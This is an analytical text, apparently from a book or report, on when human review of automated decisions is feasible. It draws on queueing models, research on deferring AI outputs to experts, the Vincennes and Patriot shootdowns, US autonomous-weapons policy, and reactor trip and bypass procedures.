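A review is possible only if the person can finish it before action becomes useless. The person has to notice that there is something to decide, understand the case, make a decision and carry it out. Suppose a battery has 60 seconds to fire, and these steps take 5, 20, 10 and 5 seconds, or 40 in total. If relaying the question and answer through a distant headquarters adds 25 seconds, the total rises to 65 and there is no longer enough time, even though the reviewer works as fast as before.

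One person may also have several cases to review at the same time. In heavy traffic, the operators in the 1985 experiment had about a minute before each aircraft reached the firing line, but they had to divide that minute among 15 aircraft. A designer who timed one operator judging one aircraft would have overestimated the time available.

The same comparison shows when a veto window is too short to count as review. If the time needed to check a proposed action is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the length of the window determines how often the reviewer can finish.

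| Veto window | Cases the reviewer can finish checking |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% |
| 15 seconds | 16% |
| 20 seconds | 50% |
| 25 seconds | 84% |
| 30 seconds | 98% |

With a ten-second veto window, the computer's result is in practice final in 98% of cases, because the reviewer can veto it only on a hunch. Even a window equal to the average checking time leaves half the cases unchecked. If four proposals appear together, each with a 30-second window, the reviewer will usually finish checking only one before all four take effect.

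An organisation can measure how long review takes by running realistic drills at the busiest expected rate, with some wrong proposals planted. If reviewers stop few of the planted errors in time, the organisation should treat the computed results as final and require the program to be accurate enough to act alone.

When there is no time to judge each case, people can still make some decisions in advance. Chinnis and colleagues mention that an air defence commander can forbid firing at aircraft on certain headings during set periods. The commander can set this rule without hurry, using knowledge of friendly flight plans, and the system can apply it instantly. Chinnis and colleagues also suggest changing the division of work with the workload. A computer might only collect and display data in quiet periods, recommend targets when the operator gets busy, and fire by itself at the peak. The person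 then has the least control during the peak, so the decisions made in advance have to cover it.

Too much time can also be a problem. Chinnis and colleagues suspected that operators with little to do would become less vigilant, and heard that crews of the fully automatic Patriot were bored. Their experiment could not test this because a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds even in light traffic.

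### Review capacity as a queue

Many reviews have no fixed deadline, but cases lose value while they wait. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 50 cases an hour, cases arrive at random, and the reviewer takes them in order. If the review times vary in the way that the standard queueing model assumes, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

1 / (μ − λ) hours,

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 40 arrivals an hour, this is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 48 arrivals an hour, it is half an hour. A 20% increase in cases makes each one take five times as long. At 50 arrivals an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit.

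At 40 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle 20% of the time. Because arrivals are uneven, the reviewer needs this spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell, even though it may look like waste to a manager.

How much the review times vary matters as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to work that passes from an AI system to human reviewers. For a single reviewer it can take the form

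average wait before review = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time,

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 in the standard model. The table adds the review itself, which takes an average of 1.2 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | All reviews take equal time (c² = 0) | Standard model (c² = 1) | A few very long reviews (c² = 3) |
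|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 40 | 3.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| 48 | 15.6 minutes | 30 minutes | 58.8 minutes |

Screening changes these figures because it removes the easy cases. If three-quarters of all cases take 0.6 minutes and the rest take 3 minutes, the average is 1.2 minutes and the reviewer can handle 50 an hour. If a computer takes over all the easy cases, the reviewer has 75% fewer cases but only 37.5% less work. Each remaining case takes 3 minutes, so the reviewer can handle only 20 an hour, and a manager who still plans for 50 will send too many.

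### When a faster draft lengthens the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that escape review and return later as extra work. These errors can lengthen the queue even if the AI system reduces the average time per task.

Suppose a team takes 10 minutes to do each task by hand. If an AI system writes a first draft, checking it takes 3 minutes, but one draft in ten contains an error that the check misses and that later takes 50 minutes to repair. The average is then 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8 minutes per task, a saving of 20%.

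| Tasks per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95 minutes | 57 minutes |

At five tasks an hour, the team has time to spare, so the harm from the occasional long repair outweighs the average time saved. At 5.7 tasks an hour, the team working by hand is nearly overloaded, and the time saved matters more. A report that gave only the average time per task would show the same 20% improvement in both situations.

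An overloaded team has to send enough tasks through the AI system to bring its total work within capacity. At 10 minutes per task by hand, 6.5 tasks an hour would take 65 minutes. Each task that goes through the AI system saves two minutes, so the backlog stops growing only if more than about 38% of tasks do. If checking and repair took more than 10 minutes per task on average, even sending every task through the system would not stop the backlog from growing. Bartolucci and Vivo derived both conditions mathematically but did not test them on a real team.

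### Charging for the delay to other cases

The basic rule for choosing which cases go to a person sets a fixed cost for each review. When reviewers are busy, a review has a further cost, because each new case delays the ones behind it. In the standard queue, the total delay that one more case adds is

μ / (μ − λ)² hours.

At 40 arrivals an hour, this is 30 minutes, of which only 6 minutes fall on the new case. At 48 an hour, it is 12.5 hours, of which 30 minutes fall on the new case.

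In the earlier example, an error cost 100, a review cost 2 and the reviewer erred 5% of the time, so the organisation accepted results with at least 93% confidence. Now suppose each minute of delay costs 0.5. When 40 cases an hour arrive for review, counting the delay to a new case lowers the threshold to 90%, and also counting the delay it causes to other cases lowers it to 78%. At 48 an hour, the total delay caused by one more case costs 375, compared with 100 for the error the review might prevent, so the organisation should send fewer cases until the queue shortens.

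Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this changing cost the shadow price of capacity. They criticize research on learning to defer for usually treating the cost of asking an expert as constant, which suits workers paid by the task but not a fixed team of fraud investigators. In their model, a program gives each case a risk score, and cases above a threshold go to reviewers. They prove that the threshold should rise as the backlog grows, so the reviewers see only the riskier cases. It should fall when the program becomes less reliable, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods.

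These adjustments conflict when a program becomes less reliable while the reviewers are already busy. If a program handles 1,000 cases an hour and sends 4% of them to the reviewer in the first example, 40 cases arrive per hour and each takes 6 minutes. If the share needing review rises to 8%, 80 arrive per hour and the backlog grows by 30 every hour. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing forever. The organisation then has to find more reviewers, slow the intake or stop using the program until someone repairs it.

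Their model assumes the controller can see when the program has become unreliable. In practice, an organisation may discover this only from reviewers' corrections, which arrive late when the review queue is long.

### Learning from experts who are busy

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a program's reliability while its experts are busy. A language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from questions that an expert has finished answering.

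If the system knew those accuracies, the best rule would be to defer when

accuracy < 1 − M / (cost of an error),

where M is the cost of asking the expert plus the future delay that the question would cause. M grows with the backlog, so the system accepts less reliable answers when the expert is busy. With the costs that Saketos and colleagues used in their main tests, an error cost 1 and an expert's answer cost 0.25. The threshold would be 75% if delay cost nothing, but with their delay cost and slow expert it never exceeds about 69%, even when nobody is waiting.

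If a model's early answers at some confidence level are good, the system may stop sending cases at that level to the expert, and then never correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy. The method of Saketos and colleagues therefore starts from a deliberately low estimate and raises it as the expert's answers come in. It defers more cases at first, but still takes the queue into account.

They tested it on real answers to mathematics and medical questions, with a simulated queue and experts who were always right. Confidence was a poor guide on the medical questions, where even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A version that treated the stated confidence as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best of their learning methods. The same approach worked well on one of the mathematics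 datasets, where one model's confidence was close to its true accuracy. Allowing for the queue made no difference when the expert answered every question before the next arrived, but it reduced losses considerably when the expert was slower.

Training a deferral rule also takes up experts' time before the system goes into use. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this time by asking at most one expert about each training case, and only when the answer is likely to change the rule. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual number of queries. It does not shorten the review queue once the system is running.

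All these rules reduce total cost by reviewing less when reviewers are busy, so a customer whose payment looks slightly suspicious may get a human review on a quiet morning and none on a busy afternoon. An organisation that owes every customer the same treatment needs enough reviewers for its busiest periods.

### Staff, records, distance and communications

Adding a second reviewer greatly reduces delays when the first is nearly fully occupied. With 48 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer who takes cases from the same queue reduces the average time per case, including waiting, from 30 minutes to about 1.6. Sharing a queue also helps when the caseload doubles along with the number of reviewers. Combining two reviewers' separate queues of 48 arrivals an hour into a single queue of 96 reduces the average time from 30 minutes to about 15, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has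 cases waiting.

Slow access to records can remove most of this capacity. If a reviewer who needs 1.2 minutes per case also has to wait 10 minutes for each file, the rate falls from 50 cases an hour to about five. An assistant or a program that collects the files beforehand can restore the original rate. Collecting files may be a better use of automation than recommending answers, since the reviewer gets more information and can still form an independent opinion.

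Distance has a similar effect. An engineer who drives an hour each way to spend 15 minutes inspecting a valve can visit three sites in an eight-hour day. The same engineer could inspect 32 valves a day from photographs, at 15 minutes each, but a photograph may not show a vibration or smell that the engineer would notice on site. The organisation might have the engineer look at photographs of every valve and visit only the doubtful ones.

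When a communication link fails, a unit can lose information as well as its reviewer. Chinnis and colleagues explain that when headquarters controls air defence centrally, it supplies the most important evidence for identifying aircraft, and the firing unit mainly carries out engagements. But the army expected communications to be interrupted frequently in a war, leaving units to identify aircraft on their own. It also expected units to make most engagements under local authority, because headquarters could not detect aircraft attacking at low altitude.

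A procedure that requires approval from headquarters needs a separate rule for when nobody there can answer. The unit may have to hold fire, or a local officer may take over the decision. That officer will often have less evidence than headquarters would, so a threshold that suited headquarters may no longer be right. Crews also need to practice working this way. Chinnis and colleagues warn that a person who normally leaves a task to the computer may be unprepared when the computer breaks down.

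### Who has the missing information

Before adding a reviewer to supply missing context, a designer should ask who has that context and whether anyone could enter it into the calculation beforehand. In the air defence simulation, the operator's extra cue was an aircraft's position on the screen, which the computer was already displaying. If the programmers had included that position in the calculation, the computer alone could have been right 77.2% of the time instead of 64.8%.

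The program would also have needed little experience to learn how reliable the cue was. After the 250 practice aircraft in one session, a simple count of how often the side of the screen indicated the right answer would usually have come within about five percentage points of the true 76%. After the same practice, the participants gave the best answer to only about three-quarters of the ties in light traffic. The experiment shows that people can pick up a cue that the designers left out. If the cue is stable and easy to record, the designers should then add it to the program.

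Some information is easy to record but becomes available only during the case. For example, a guard might see aircraft markings that radar cannot detect. The guard can enter the observation as a cue for the computer to combine with the others. Because entering it takes time, each expected observation should have its own button.

Operators can also add whole rules. In the experiment by Adelman and colleagues (1993), letting operators create rules for the expert system improved performance with every display, though by less than the researchers had expected. Such a rule applies the operator's knowledge to every later case without taking more of the operator's time, but it repeats any mistake in that knowledge. Someone should check new rules against past cases before the system acts on them on its own.

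Other facts are too varied to list in advance, and only a person can recognise that they matter. Screening worked in the 1985 experiment because the operators' extra cue was most useful when the computer's cues were tied, but it would not flag the damaged friendly aircraft that shows all four hostile signs. In cases like this, the person who has the information needs a way to intervene, such as a pilot who can radio the battery or an operator who can halt any engagement.

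Sometimes nobody has the missing information, and a review only adds delay. If time allows, it is better to wait for more information or collect it. Otherwise the system has to act on the probability and on how serious each of the two errors would be, or use whichever default does less harm.

### Procedures for different conditions

The table matches common conditions to procedures. Where several conditions apply, the time limit comes first, because no reviewer can help after the deadline.

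| Condition | Procedure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to act, and the computer receives the important cues | Final result from a counting rule or Bayesian computation, within limits that people set beforehand | Error rates without any human correction |
| Enough time, few cases, and a reviewer with extra information | Review of every case before action | Whether the reviewer's changes are right often enough |
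| Many cases, only some of them unclear | Screening, with a way for people to call up the rest | Accuracy on unflagged cases |
| Reviewers nearly fully occupied | Review of the cases where it prevents the most harm, or more reviewers | Waiting times at the busiest hour |
| Program less reliable and reviewers already full | Slower intake, or a pause in using the program | How quickly anyone notices the change |
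| Link to the reviewer may fail | A safe default, or a local person with authority to decide | Performance in drills without the link |
| Extra fact that is stable and easy to record | Addition of the fact to the calculation | Its likelihood ratio in past cases |
| Extra fact that a person observes during the case | Person enters the fact and the computer combines the evidence | Time needed to enter it |
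| Exceptions too varied to list | Judgemental synthesis, with power to stop the action | How often claimed exceptions are real |
| Nobody has the missing information | Delay to gather evidence, or the less harmful default | Cost of waiting |

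## Air defence and targeting

In the 1985 simulation, half of all aircraft were hostile and every aircraft supplied every cue. Real crews have a harder task because most of the aircraft they see on radar are friendly or civilian, cues go missing, and a pilot whose identification equipment has failed may not know it.

### How crews identify aircraft

The most direct cue to an aircraft's identity comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or ground unit sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. IFF uses several kinds of code, called modes. Civil controllers use one to track airliners, and armed forces use others, including the encrypted Mode 4, which an enemy can't easily imitate.

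A correct encrypted reply is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than silence is that it is hostile. Suppose 95% of friendly aircraft answer a challenge correctly and one hostile aircraft in 1,000 does. A correct reply then has a likelihood ratio of 950 in favour of "friendly", while silence has a ratio of about 20 in favour of "hostile". Silence is even weaker evidence where there are airliners, because they don't answer encrypted military challenges.

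Identification challenges can also do harm. Chinnis and colleagues heard that the fully automatic Patriot challenged aircraft so often that it damaged the aircraft's transponders. Some expected crews to stop sending challenges in combat because the enemy could exploit the signal.

Crews of the Hawk and Patriot systems had other cues, such as flight plans, safe-passage corridors, and limits on speed, altitude and bearing that friendly pilots had to observe. They could also identify an aircraft as hostile if it attacked friendly troops or dropped chaff, which confuses radar. Most of these cues show whether a pilot is following the rules, which is only indirect evidence of whose side the pilot is on. Several can mislead at once if a friendly pilot or the battery has out-of-date instructions.

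Patriot's computer combined the cues into a weighted score, while Hawk's officers combined them in their heads. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (STANAG 4162, 2009) sets out a Bayesian method. A computer converts each source's report into probabilities, using a procedure specific to that kind of source, then combines the probabilities and assigns the aircraft an identity. The standard also covers data exchange between units and has a section on sources that depend on one another. If a ship sends its conclusion to a battery that has already used the ship's radar data, the battery may count the same evidence twice. A newer edition has replaced the 2009 one.

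The method can leave the decision to a person. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a prototype based on a draft of the standard. It combined local data with data from other units, recommended an identity, and gave the operator as much explanation as he wanted.

If a display gives a 50% chance that an aircraft is friendly, there may be no evidence, or two good sensors may contradict each other. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that operators need to see the difference, and uses a method that allows part of the belief from each sensor to stay uncommitted. For example, one sensor's reading might assign 0.8 to "friendly" and another's 0.8 to "hostile", each leaving 0.2 uncommitted. Multiplying these gives 0.16 for each identity, 0.04 uncommitted and 0.64 for conflict. With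 no evidence at all, the whole 1.0 stays uncommitted. An operator who sees a large conflict can look for a faulty sensor, or for two aircraft that the computer has mistaken for one, but if all the belief is uncommitted, the operator needs more data.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computer and weapon system. The recordings showed that the aircraft stayed inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, sent a civilian transponder code, and climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

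The captain's advisers told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. An operator had announced an F-14 after his equipment picked up one momentary reply in a military code. The equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification.

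The false descent is harder to explain. A petty officer reported over an internal circuit that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the altitude on his console too, but passed the report on without checking. He testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." One reviewer estimated that the first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The aircraft flew two or three miles in that time, so at the reported rate it would have lost 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Checking the altitude twice would have shown that it was climbing.

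The ship detected the airliner seven minutes before firing, and the captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard at 30 knots. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and the airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings. Crist cited a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack misreads or rejects data that don't fit.

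The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. In Bayesian terms, they disagreed about a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 90% of airliners at that point would be climbing and that, before considering altitude, an attack is as likely as not.

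| Share of attackers that would be climbing | Chance of attack if the aircraft is climbing | Chance of attack if it is descending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 89% |
| 80% | 47% | 67% |

The first row is closer to Crist's view, and the second to Crowe's. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would probably still have fired. If he was right, that default label was a large part of the problem, since the captain would fire unless something showed that the aircraft was harmless.

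People already made the identification themselves, so giving them more authority would not have helped. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. A better display might have helped, because the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time and the captain relied on what his officers told him. Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on those screens.

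Fogarty had no access to the wreckage or the flight recorder. Crowe put the main blame on Iran, which Iran disputed. Crowe's first public account had wrongly described the aircraft as diving and outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the Vincennes, people misreported accurate data. In Iraq 15 years later, Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications by the computer.

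On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew challenged the aircraft, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board. They had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

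The British inquiry found that the programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

They also lacked information that might have made them doubt the computer. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but Mode 1 would not have been an independent check, because it relied on the same transponder as the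 other code. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and if that failure disabled the whole transponder, a Mode 1 challenge would have gone unanswered too.

After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that commanders kept the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries under him were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18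 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks it was searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the aircraft instead.

The added approval step failed because one switch both prepared the launcher and authorised it to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unwarranted.

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The computer's label therefore also determined which rules applied to the Tornado, since a crew that took it for an anti-radiation missile could fire in self-defence.

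### Rare errors among many friendly flights

Patriot's record in 2003 looks very good or very bad depending on how it is measured. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one per 20,000. But those two were among only 11 targets it engaged, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate, 18% of engagements, unacceptable.

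Both figures are correct. The 41,000 flights and roughly 60 Patriot units made about 2.5 million possible pairings of a flight with a unit. Even if a unit shot down a friendly aircraft in only one pairing in a million, the expected number of shootdowns would be two or three.

The breadth of the computer's criteria also matters because friendly flights far outnumber missiles. If 5% of the 41,000 flights didn't answer a challenge, there would be 2,050 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles. The table assumes that all the missiles fit the computer's criteria, and that silent flights fit them as often as other friendly flights do.

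| Friendly flights that fit the criteria | Silent friendly flights that fit | Chance that a silent track that fits is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 205 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 20.5 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 98% |

These figures show that a crew can't judge a label from the flight path and the lack of a response alone, and also has to know how much friendly traffic is in the area. They are not estimates for either shootdown, because a single battery detects only part of the traffic and the computer classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile.

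Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else was flying and the risk of a mistake mattered less. Studies he worked on in the late 1970s and early 1980s supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded. The general in charge of air defence later complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

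The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4, and better links between air defence systems. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had the authority to wait, so better links may matter most. The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong and now teaches operators to question its classifications. Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

### Self-defence and planned strikes

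A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 33 seconds. If an interceptor takes 15 of those seconds to reach it, a person has 18 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and decide. Planners of an air strike on a fixed building may have hours or days.

A difference in the time available for review can justify different procedures even when the computer is equally accurate. Suppose a program labels 100 objects as incoming missiles, but five of them are friendly aircraft. If no reviewer can finish in time, requiring review saves the five aircraft but lets 95 missiles through. Now suppose the program labels 100 sites as enemy headquarters, again with five mistakes, and the strikes are planned for tomorrow. Reviewers can spend an hour on each site. If they catch four of the five mistakes, they prevent four wrongful attacks, with some delay.

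Context that the system lacks also matters more for planned strikes than for missile defence. Before a planned strike, a reviewer can look at recent photographs, ask whether a clinic has moved into the building, or find out when the people next door will be away. Hardly any such information would change the decision to intercept a ballistic missile, as long as the object really is a missile.

The need for speed therefore justifies making a result final only if the label is reliable. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Iran Air 655 both believed they were defending themselves and had about a minute or less to decide, but the labels they acted on were wrong. Commanders can make a final result safer by settling some things beforehand, such as the route friendly aircraft will take back to base. They can also allow automatic fire only against objects on a ballistic path and require approval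 for everything else. Hawley reports that after the second shootdown, the Air Force instead took over all authority to fire. Missile engagements are often too short to ask its permission, so this effectively removed Patriot from combat.

Some targets fall between these cases. A mobile missile launcher may drive off within ten minutes, which is long enough to check a photograph but not to send someone to look. Planners have to compare the chance of losing the launcher with the chance that the review finds a mistake.

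### Programs that propose targets

Some AI systems search photographs, intercepted signals and other records for objects or people that resemble known targets. Others start from a list of targets and propose, for example, which aircraft should attack each one, with what weapon and when.

A proposed course of action is usually easier to check than the identification of a target. A planner can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel, or whether two attacks would interfere with each other. But it may be impossible to establish whether a man in a photograph is a fighter, even after a strike. Without reliable information about which identifications were correct, nobody can measure how often the program or its reviewers are wrong.

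Searching a whole population makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 fighters, and a program flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 9,990 other people, so only about 8% of the people it flags are fighters. A commander who heard that the program was "99% accurate" could easily assume that nearly all of them were. Designers can reduce the problem by searching a smaller area or requiring evidence from several independent sources.

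When proposals arrive faster, reviewers also have less time to review each one. The table assumes ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and a program that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Proposals per day | Review time for each | Wrong proposals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 50 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 500 |

Ten times as many proposals would do more than ten times the harm if hurried reviewers missed a larger share of the errors. Screening might help, as it did in the 1985 experiment, but only if the program can identify its doubtful proposals. Armed forces seldom publish the figures that outsiders need to judge a particular system, such as how long each review takes and how many proposals reviewers reject.

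Official guidance for the people who review such proposals is also incomplete. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares allied policies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for individual units, because formal doctrine does not yet include them. Meanwhile, the pressure for speed is growing. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

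### US rules and the international talks

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. A later version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. According to a department summary, its central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions.

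The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and according to an essay in War on the Rocks, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It does require senior officials to approve many such systems before development and again before use. It exempts from this approval some systems that operate under human supervision, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive thus makes much the same distinction between urgent defence and other attacks.

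CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A newer edition may have different terms from the 2023 one. Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

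Some senators want to put the principle into law, which a defence secretary could not change alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate bill, Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would also set requirements for human judgement. Neither of the committee's phrases specifies how much time or information a person must have. Air defence systems had to meet a similarly undefined standard, "positive human control", for about 20 years, and in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having someone at the console.

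Proposals also differ on what the rules should cover. Tan wants tighter definitions within the existing directive. The CSIS analysis argues for treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter when a program proposes a target and a person fires an ordinary missile at it. The missile has little or no autonomy, but the program may have influenced the choice of target more than the person did.

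Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. There is still no treaty specifically on these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the countries have not agreed on how to define them.

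### Should a person have to approve every attack?

One argument for requiring a person's approval is that the person may have information the computer lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is due back. Another is that someone should be answerable for a decision to kill. A third is that if every battery runs the same program, an aircraft the program misidentifies as a target is in danger from all of them, whereas one crew may hold fire where another would not. Crews with the same training can also share errors, so this third argument is strongest when crews have independent information.

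Opponents reply that human approval is sometimes impossible. The War on the Rocks essay points out that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A drone that needs permission for each attack cannot attack once an enemy jams its link. The essay also argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight, which existing conventional weapons don't have. It says the judgement that matters is the commander's decision to authorise force before deploying the weapon.

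How well approval before launch works depends on how much can change afterwards. A commander can know nearly everything relevant beforehand if the weapon will search a small patch of open sea for five minutes. If it will search a town for 12 hours, people will come and go, and the commander's information will be out of date long before the weapon attacks. Limits on area, duration and type of target can therefore partly replace a person's approval of each attack, and they still apply when the communications link fails.

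Another objection is that people are bad at supervising automated systems. Hawley, who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, concludes that they are very poor at it because they can't stay alert for hours and then understand a situation in seconds. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice. Automation bias makes the problem worse. The objection is serious when a tired operator with a single screen gives nominal approval, but weaker for a planned strike, where the reviewer can take an hour, consult other sources and send the proposal back.

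## Industrial plants, aircraft and inspection lines

A reactor or chemical plant usually has an option that is always safe, which is to stop. Designers can therefore let a computed result shut the plant down without anyone's approval. An air defence crew has no such option, because holding fire can be as deadly as firing.

### From sensor to trip

In a typical pressurised water reactor, voting sensors monitor quantities such as cooling water pressure. When they trigger an automatic shutdown, or trip, logic circuits cut the power to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power cut also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down. Many chemical plants apply the same principle to valves, using compressed air to hold a valve open against a spring that closes it if the air supply fails.

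Nobody has to approve a trip because missing an emergency costs far more than shutting down unnecessarily. Suppose an unneeded shutdown costs $1 million and a missed emergency costs $1 billion. By the formula for unequal costs, shutting down is cheaper whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.1%. An operator vetoing the trip would have to be more than 99.9% sure that there was no emergency, and would have only seconds to decide.

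A reactor still needs cooling to be safe after the chain reaction stops. At first, the fuel gives off several per cent of its full-power heat, so other automatic systems have to keep water flowing over it.

### Who may bypass a trip

Technicians sometimes have to disconnect a sensor to test or repair it. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, cites a licence condition that forbids operating, maintaining or testing a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety devices are connected and working. A site can therefore bypass one sensor only if the remaining protection is enough. Another condition requires suitably qualified people appointed by the licensee to control any operation that may affect safety. In the United States, a reactor's licence limits how long such safety devices may be out of service.

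For chemical plants, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the standard IEC 61511 as good practice. This standard calls for a key or password on bypass switches, and allows a plant to keep running with a device bypassed only if other measures make up for the lost protection. A good bypass permit states which device is bypassed, why, who approved it and when the approval ends, so that the next shift knows about the bypass.

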